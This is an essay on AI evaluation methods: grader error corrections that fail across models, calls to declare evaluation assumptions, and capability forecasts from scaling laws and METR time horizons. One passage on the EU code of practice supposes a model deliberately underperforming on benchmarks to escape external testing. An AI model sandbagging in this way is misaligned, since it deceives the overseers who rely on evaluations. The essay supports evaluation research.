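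The share of wrong answers a grader accepts can change when the mix of answers changes. For example, a grader might accept 10% of short wrong answers and 30% of long ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it accepts 20% of wrong answers overall. If 80% of a newer model's wrong answers are long, that average rises to 26%, even though the grader treats each kind of answer as before.

The third possibility is that a more capable model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader accepts 50% of them. This corresponds to what Maraun calls a sensitivity-related change, though the term doesn't refer to a grader's sensitivity. If 60% of the model's answers are right, the grader now accepts 74%. The old formula converts this to 77%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 74%. The acceptance rate alone can't reveal the problem, because a model that was right 77% of the time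 would get the same 74% from an unchanged grader.

Machine-learning researchers classify such changes by what stays fixed. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) discuss the grader formula in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* under the name Adjusted Classify and Count, which estimates how common something is from an imperfect classifier. It suits prior probability shift, where the share of positive cases changes but positive and negative cases each look as they did before, so the error rates stay the same. They note that this condition is hard to fulfil or verify in practice. They tested the formula on Amazon product reviews, training a classifier on 5,000 reviews and estimating the share of favourable ones in new samples of 500. When that share differed from the training data by about 50 percentage points, the raw count was wrong by 17 points on average and the corrected count by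 9.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between each input and the truth stays the same. A correction that consists of one average then fails, but evaluators can often fix it without any new knowledge of the truth. In the mixture example, they can correct short and long answers separately, using the old human marks. González and colleagues make the same point about plankton surveys, which group many species into broad classes. If one species becomes more common, the estimate for its class can be wrong, but counting each species separately would reduce the problem to ordinary prior probability shift. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes a more general method, reweighting the old calibration data to match the new inputs.

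Concept shift is a change in the relation itself, as when a kind of answer that used to be right in most cases is now a persuasive mistake. Reweighting the old data cannot help, because they contain the old relation. González and colleagues knew of no method in their field that counters concept shift, and conclude that any attempt must involve further learning, possibly from new labelled examples. For a grader, those examples would be the new model's answers, marked by people.

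Sometimes an evaluator cannot even tell from the data whether the relation has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the old and new inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement. If no earlier model scored above 60% on a hacking test and a new one scores 85%, the calibration data contain no relation between that score and real ability that could have changed. The evaluator must extend the old relation by some rule, as quantile mapping must for a day hotter than any in its calibration period. I think this is the most common situation in frontier AI, where decisions usually concern the most capable system so far.

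### Calls to state the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart made the broadest early demand for evaluators to declare what they take for granted. *Declare and Justify* (2024), which preceded their paper on the limits of evaluations, lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models:

- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task that it represents.
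- The evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

Forecasts of future models need seven assumptions. Some of these extend the earlier list to precursor capabilities, and others concern the forecast itself, such as whether the evaluators track every input that makes models more capable. Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that no track record of accurate forecasts existed, and worried that models might become dangerous before there had been enough generations to build one. Their list, which they call non-exhaustive, covers elicitation and forecasting well but omits errors in grading.

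They wanted regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. They also wanted development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. Their case is strong against treating evaluations as a guarantee of safety, but weaker against treating them as estimates. A bias correction can be useful without being certain, and a record of past errors would help show how far to trust it.

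Later proposals ask for disclosure, but most do not call for a halt. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify their modelling choices. NIST recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that evaluation reports should document the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk.

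The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models goes further. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) commits developers to estimate when they will have a model that passes the next risk level, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for safety would no longer hold. For a grader, one such condition could be that it marks a new model's wrong answers as correct more often than it did the wrong answers in the calibration sample.

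The code also allows a developer to rely partly on an old assessment. A new model can count as "similarly safe" to one that has already passed, and so be exempt from independent external testing, if it raises no materially different risk scenario and scores no higher on benchmarks of general and risky capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. This keeps the developer from applying an old assessment to a clearly more capable model. Climate scientists cannot limit themselves in this way, because the climate is warming. But comparing scores still assumes that the benchmarks have the same bias for both models. A more capable model that deliberately did badly on them would meet the condition on scores. The code also excludes models with known differences in capability or propensity, but this would exclude such a model only if someone had noticed the difference.

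## Do corrections for grading errors carry over to other models?

A correction for grading errors carries over to another model only if the automated grader misjudges that model's answers at the same rates as before. In several tests the rates differed, and sometimes the corrected score was less accurate than the raw one. Evaluators can check whether the rates have changed by having people mark a sample of the new model's answers.

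### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The formula that corrects a grader's score for its sensitivity and specificity comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In its general form it reads

true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where the raw share is the share of answers that the grader accepts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by adding up the right answers that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that it accepts by mistake:

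raw share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true share gives the correction.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their main example. If 60% of a model's answers are right, this grader correctly accepts 54% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 12%, so the raw score is 66%. The formula corrects this to (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 60%. This grader's raw score is too high for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any model above that, and the formula corrects for both.

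The formula assumes that the grader's error rates don't change. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when a new model gets a different share of answers right, provided that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. They defend this condition by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same grader and prompt throughout. That is a weak defence, since the same grader can still miss one model's mistakes more often than another's. They acknowledge in an appendix that length, style or type of prompt could violate the condition.

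Suppose an evaluator keeps using the old rates, 0.9 and 0.7, on a new model that also gets 60% of its answers right:

| Actual specificity on the new model | Raw score | Corrected score | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66% | 60% | +6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 73% | +14 | +13 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 47% | −2 | −13 |

The correction barely helps when specificity falls to 0.5. When specificity rises to 0.9, the raw score is nearly right and the correction makes it less accurate, as the break-even rule for climate models would predict.

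Lee and colleagues did not test whether a correction carries over between real models. In a simulation, they varied the share of right answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75% while keeping the true share in the test set at 50%. Of the estimates they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but they held the grader's error rates constant. They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. But they calibrated each model's correction on a random tenth of that model's own comparisons, so no correction was tested on a different model.

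Even there, correcting the scores with a small calibration set could make the ranking less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the raw scores put all six models in the right order in 86% of trials, compared with only 46% for the corrected scores. When the researchers used 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected scores got the order right in 75% of trials and the raw scores in 61%. Correcting scores with too little calibration data is like fitting a climate correction on too few rainy days.

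### When two models share one calibration

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when evaluators calibrate a grader on one model and apply the result to another. Fiedler summarises a grader's quality by an index called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so when two models share a calibration, the corrected gap between them is the raw gap divided by J. A J of 0.6 enlarges the gap by two thirds, and a J of 0.1 makes it ten times as large, including any part of it caused by the grader treating the two models differently. Fiedler shows that no other formula avoids this enlargement, because any estimator that shares a calibration and recovers the true gap has to divide by J.

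If evaluators calibrate on model B and apply the correction to model A, the error in A's score is

error = [A's true share × Δsensitivity − (1 − A's true share) × Δspecificity] ÷ J of B,

where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. In the table above, a specificity 0.2 lower on the new model gives 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 13 points too high.

Fiedler then simulated two models, one of them truly 5 points better than the other. In one series, J differed by 0.05 between the models while its overall level varied. The shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate levels of J, and the bias worsened as J fell. In the other series, J was 0.3 for the weaker model and up to 0.3 higher for the stronger one. At the largest difference, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

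The most striking result comes from real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with a known answer key. Fiedler compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and used only Qwen's answers to them, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a newcomer without human marks. With Mistral Large as the grader, the biology results were as follows:

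| | True score | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemma's lead, in points | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |

(The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the last column does not subtract exactly.) The correction turned a true lead of 4.8 points into a deficit of 33, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. With a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, the deficit was 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 after.

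The main cause is a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. In Fiedler's formula, these differences lower Gemma's corrected score by about 46 points, which is most of the 52-point error. The second grader also accepted 74.6% of Gemma's right answers, which suggests that the problem was in the answers. Perhaps Gemma's explanations often didn't point clearly to an option once the final letter was removed.

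Fiedler proposes estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check would have given clear warning in biology, where the interval excluded zero for both graders, but not in mathematics, where the intervals included zero. In mathematics, Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the raw scores put it 4.6 points behind with one grader and 3.8 with the other, and the shared correction widened those deficits to 8.9 and 5.7. In engineering, Mistral Large's true lead was 1.2 points, but the raw scores put it at 9.3, and the correction raised it to 20.8.

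Fiedler chose the two models because they perform similarly, and they are also similar in age. The case therefore shows that a grader's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers, but not that those rates change in a particular direction as models become more capable.

The rates do not differ between every pair of models, however. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a calibration on one system's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts and checked it on four others. It carried over to three of them but failed for the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful and whose quality it overstated by 0.31 on average. The test used GPT-5's scores as the true scores, so it shows that a cheap grader's relation to a stronger grader was stable, but does not show the same for its relation to human judgement.

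*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked a grader that decides whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. Its net bias was almost the same for items from a Claude model (−0.041) as for items from three other models (−0.039). The choice of catalogue mattered much more, with error rates of 2.3% on a film catalogue and 21.8% on Amazon's. The bias may also have differed between recommending models within the Amazon catalogue, but only 14 labelled items provide evidence on this. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) also found that corrections depend on the material being graded. Error rates estimated on a full test set over-corrected scores on easier subsets of the same test, and a larger sample would not have solved the problem.

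### Older graders and stronger models

A test that moves from older models to newer ones is more relevant to future systems. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained graders on answers from four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and tested them on answers from five stronger models, which solved 42 to 50%. The graders had to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model. All nine graders, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods, did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved performance on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

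The direction is consistent, but a drop of this size doesn't necessarily ruin a correction. For example, the sensitivity and specificity of a grader of single answers might both fall from 0.80 to 0.74. If 60% of the new model's answers were right, the old correction would give 58%, because the two changes partly cancel. If only specificity fell, by the same 0.06, the corrected score would be 4 points too high. Singh and colleagues measured overall accuracy in pairwise comparisons, which doesn't show how a grader's errors would divide between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

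A grader that is weaker than the model it marks can produce much larger errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. On the other 20 questions, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85, but the grader marks those 5 wrong and gives it 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95, but the grader marks those 15 wrong and gives it 85.

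The bias is therefore +10 points for model A and −10 for model B. An evaluator who subtracted A's bias from B's score would report 75 instead of 95. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to B's score with A's error rates would give an impossible 255%, because J is negative for those rates.

This is an extreme case, since real models miss some questions that weaker models get right. But Dorner and colleagues also found strong distortions with real models. The ranking of the ten best models changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the older MMLU exam, supplied the answer key. A grader can avoid the problem if it has the correct answers or can check the work by running it, as with many programming tasks. The risk is greatest when the grader must rely on its own knowledge to recognise a mistake.

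### Changing the grader

Evaluators can use a stronger grader for stronger models, but the old grader's error rates then no longer apply. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the grader. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46% with the smallest of four Qwen3 graders to 68% with the largest. On PandaLM, a broader test, it went from 78% to 77%. Successive releases of MiniMax, another company's model, brought no reliable improvement on any of the tests.

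Stronger graders were still biased, though less so. The smallest Qwen3 model reversed its verdict in 32% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and the newest MiniMax model still did so in 14.7%. If a model's score rises after a change of grader, the new grader may therefore account for the whole rise.

However, a change of grader is easier to deal with than a change in the model under test. Fiedler notes that evaluators can estimate a new grader's error rates without any new human work, by running it on answers that people have already marked. But people have not yet marked a new model's answers.

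### Calibrating on each model

The most direct remedy is to have people mark some answers from every model under evaluation. Prediction-powered inference, a method that combines a few human marks with many automated ones, works this way:

estimate = grader's average on many answers + average of (human mark − grader's mark) on a small sample.

Suppose the grader accepts 66% of a model's 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200 answers from the same model, the grader accepts 65% and people accept 60%. Subtracting the 5-point difference gives an estimate of 61% for the share people would accept. Mean correction in climate science uses the same subtraction, but here the sample and the score it corrects come from the same model. Lee and colleagues point out that the 5-point correction would generally not carry over to a model of different ability.

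A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its marks are less informative, and uses only the human marks when the grader is useless. It was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparison. In the biology case it put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate error rates for each model also removed the false deficit, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

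This remedy requires human labour, and the grader saves the least labour when it marks the most capable models. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it marks, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half, however many automated marks are available. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

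Lee and colleagues calculate that, with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before it can outperform having humans mark the same number of the model's answers directly. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

Calibrating on small samples is a poor compromise. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calibrated an automatic scorer separately for two experimental conditions, using 48 cases for each, and the interval for the corrected difference between them still included zero. More cases would have narrowed the interval, but evaluators would still have to assume that the calibration cases resembled those in the main comparison. In the study of recommenders, the film catalogue provided only three labelled examples of invented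 items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Audits, bounds and what the data can identify

Landesberg and Narayan test the old calibration on a small sample from each new model before relying on it. They check whether the average difference between the calibrated and trusted scores is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator either recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score. They caught the failure on the unhelpful system this way. But a test with few trusted scores can miss a moderate shift, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

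Evaluators can also work with a range of error rates. In the example at the start, suppose they know only that specificity on the new model is between 0.5 and 0.9, with sensitivity still at 0.9. A raw score of 66% then means the true share is between 40% and 70%. The width of that range shows how much of the apparent precision came from assuming a constant specificity.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical version of this idea in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They restrict the grader's error rates to plausible intervals when estimating a model's failure rate, which adds a little bias but reduces random error. Their basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% against comparable methods, and a version that treats cases separately by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The intervals come from human marks on the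 same model's answers, so the method helps when those marks are scarce but doesn't provide bounds for a model whose answers nobody has marked.

Without trusted marks, some biases are impossible to estimate. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied graders that compare answers in pairs and favour elaborate ones. If elaborate answers keep winning, they may be better, or the grader may favour elaboration. A statistical model predicts exactly the same verdicts if it adds a point of quality to every elaborate answer and takes a point off the grader's preference for elaboration. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about how much of elaborate answers' advantage came from quality and how much from the grader's preference, and 26 times as many comparisons added none.

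Corrections for this bias therefore rest on an assumption, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In the researchers' tests, correction did harm once the correlation between the two passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. If a newer model's answers are both longer and better, such a correction could remove part of a real improvement.

Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. Evaluators can check whether the correction improves agreement with ten or more trusted labels, or they can isolate the effect of elaboration by showing the grader the same content in a short and a long form. The bias also depended on the grader. Correction helped five cheap graders identify 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers, but it made no difference for the most capable graders. Those answers were collections of true and false statements about simple factual questions,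 so the result doesn't show that a capable grader would be equally unbiased on work it couldn't have produced itself.

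## Do capability forecasts fitted on earlier models predict later ones?

Forecasts fitted on earlier models have predicted later test scores fairly well over a few months, with typical errors of 8 to 10 percentage points for the best methods. Over longer periods, their main weakness is the assumption that progress continues at a constant rate. Since 2024, the length of tasks AI models can complete has grown faster than the long-run trend implied, and most human forecasters also underestimated progress. By 2026, models solved nearly every problem in some tests, which left forecasters without accurate measurements to extrapolate from.

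### From computing power to test scores

The oldest method starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates the resources used to train a language model to its loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used version in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from existing models, and a forecaster holds all five constant. If α is 0.3, making a model ten times larger halves the second term, and another tenfold increase halves it again. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also gives the lowest loss that a given amount of computation can achieve.

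Such laws hold over many orders of magnitude, according to the survey of earlier work by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. But nobody decides whether a model is dangerous from its loss. The forecaster needs a further step to task scores, and usually assumes an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(a × log computing power + b), where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−u)

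If u rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The forecaster now also holds a and b constant.

This second step is less reliable. Owen found in 2024 that computing power predicted models' combined performance on a large set of tasks, but not their performance on individual tasks. Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are scored. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. As its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 80% and then 90%, the share of tasks it completes rises from 3% to 11% and then 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that apparently sudden jumps in ability can become smooth under a different scoring rule. That helps a forecaster who can observe the individual steps, but the jump is just as important if a cyberattack works only when every step does.

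The loss formula also leaves out training after the initial phase and the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. A company can improve a model through either one without changing N or D.

### Regressions across released models

Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used to train their models, so some researchers look for patterns across public models. Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as "observational scaling laws". They compared many models on several benchmarks and found that a single weighted combination of the scores accounted for about 80% of the variation. They treated it as a measure of general capability and used an S-curve to predict scores on other tests from it.

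Pimpale and colleagues adapted the method to forecast the best models of a future date. Their version has two equations:

general capability = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × general capability + f)

They fitted the first equation only on models that were the best available when they came out, and the second on all models. The forecast assumes a constant speed of progress, c, and a constant relation between general capability and the test, given by e and f. Either can change without the other. For example, a new training method might speed up progress in everything, or improve programming much more than the fitted relation predicts.

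They tried measuring general capability with the combined benchmark score and with the Elo rating, which summarises people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They also tried predicting scores directly from computing power or release date, which made six methods in all.

They backtested all six on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method on the first group and predicted the second. Then they fitted it on the first two groups to predict the third, and on the first three to predict the fourth. These are the typical errors for the best models in each later group, in percentage points:

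| Method | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that miss by 8 or 9 points are accurate enough to be useful. But each later group contained few leading models, and picking the best of six methods on so little data makes that method look more accurate than it is. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts, so the backtest can't show whether errors grow as forecasts extend further beyond the fitted models.

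Their own forecasts extended much further. In February 2025, they used release dates and Elo ratings to predict how AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) would perform in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they expected agents to score 54% with simple supporting software and 87% with the best available. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they expected 55% and 66% respectively. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

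In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, so the higher of the two forecasts for that test seems to have been slightly too optimistic. The error is about as large as the backtest would suggest, and smaller than the difference that supporting software can make. In early 2025, one Claude model solved 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

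Forecasts based on less data were much more uncertain. The RE-Bench forecast used scores from only eight models. Its best estimate was that agents would match the expert level around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### The length of task a model can complete

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, and each one stops at 100. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, therefore measures models by the length of task they can complete. It has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. For each AI model, it then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

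log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts success half the time. The log-odds of success are zero at that length, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). If α is 6, β is 1 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the curve predicts 88% success on 16-minute tasks and 27% on 128-minute tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, and the model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

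METR estimates α and β afresh for every model. The forecast comes from a second equation, fitted to the horizons of successive leading models:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

Here the forecaster assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR chose this exponential form because it fitted AI models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-curve over time would allow for a slowdown, but its early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously. Data on past models therefore can't establish when growth will slow.

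The time a task takes a human may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, about an hour. Some of the rapid growth between them may come from crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises.

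Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and the new formula did better in cross-validation. But the cross-validation used only existing models and did not account for their release dates, so the better score does not make the trend more reliable for predicting next year's models.

### Has the doubling time stayed constant?

METR's first estimate, from March 2025, was that models' time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a measured horizon of 56 minutes. Extrapolating at METR's estimated rate to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later gives a horizon of about 2¼ hours, while METR measured 4.8 hours. The extrapolation was too low by a factor of two, but the difference could be noise because the interval around the measurement ran from 1.8 to 21 hours.

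METR (2026) released a new version of the measurement in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks longer than eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time, in days, depends on both the task set and the period:

| Models included | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

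(The new figure for 2019 onwards still uses old measurements for models from before 2023.)

A 5-hour horizon grows to 18 hours after a year if it doubles every 196 days, to 35 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and to 86 hours if it doubles every 89 days. The long-run figure averages a slow early period with a fast recent one, so it is less stable than it looks in the table. Forecasters have to choose their calibration years, as climate scientists do, and here that choice affects the forecast more than any refinement of the curve.

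The difference between the two columns has another cause, a change in the task set. The models are mostly the same. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which produces a slightly different trend. The new estimate for models from 2023 is within the old one's margin of error, but METR cautions that this margin is meant for an entirely separate set of tasks, and the two sets largely overlap.

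Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. METR measured these times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, just as subtracting a simulated past from a simulated future cancels a constant bias. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. This could happen if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

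An error in the doubling time compounds, so the forecast error grows with distance from the fitted range even if the new rate is constant. If a forecaster uses 196 days when the true figure is 131, the forecast is too low by a factor of two after about 13 months and by a factor of four after 26.

A forecast can also go wrong quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth looked faster. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 for the previous leader. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities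 (again)*, 2026). METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra based the revision partly on examples outside METR's test, such as agents writing a web browser.

The acceleration may have a cause that no fit to older models could have captured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. If that is correct, the doubling time depends on the capability that forecasters want to predict and would shorten as models improve, much as warming melts snow and the loss of snow adds to the warming. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that automated research could make capabilities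 grow too fast for evaluators to keep up.

### What people predicted

Judgement-based forecasts have no fixed parameters, so their failures are weaker evidence about the stationarity assumption, but they do show how much recent progress surprised people who had seen the trends. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including some that Todd had made for the LEAP forecasting panel.

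| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

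FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. When it appeared in late 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI "for several years at least", as Grey and Segerie recount. OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% within months. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, still expected models to take until 2030 to reach 97%.

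The survey forecasts for open problems were further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved math problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two explanations for the low forecasts. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one, which is an informal version of choosing calibration years. Second, Todd thought of progress in percentage points. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success.

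Correcting the second mistake would not have made the FrontierMath forecast accurate. An S-curve over time that passes through 25% at the end of 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025 reaches only a little over 50% in September 2026. Two scores from different set-ups are a poor basis for a fit, but they show that reaching the actual score of 94% required much faster progress than in the year before, even on the appropriate scale.

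Not all judgements were too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress to superhuman AI. Two of its authors checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later raised this to about 75% after more data arrived. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's time-horizon forecast of 6 hours at 80% reliability looked about right in October. Todd's sample is a personal selection and covers one unusually fast period, so it can't establish that people generally underestimate AI.

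For safety planning, an error in the date can matter more than an error in the score. A developer who trusted the forecast of 97% in 2030 would have expected to have more than three years left to prepare for models this capable.

### When models reach the top of a test

A test is saturated when the leading models solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Todd had not expected FrontierMath to saturate so fast. The best score is 94%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

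On the S-curve, an improvement that takes a model from 50% to 60% would take one at 94% to about 96%. A few faulty questions or unlucky attempts could hide that difference. Even a far more capable model could score at most 6 points above the one at 94%, so its score would be almost useless for measuring how much better it was.

A saturated test's score stays the same while capability rises, so the test underestimates each new model's capability by more than the last one's. The cap in standard quantile mapping is a milder problem because the simulated temperatures above the cap are still available for a better correction rule to use, whereas a saturated test never records the higher capability.

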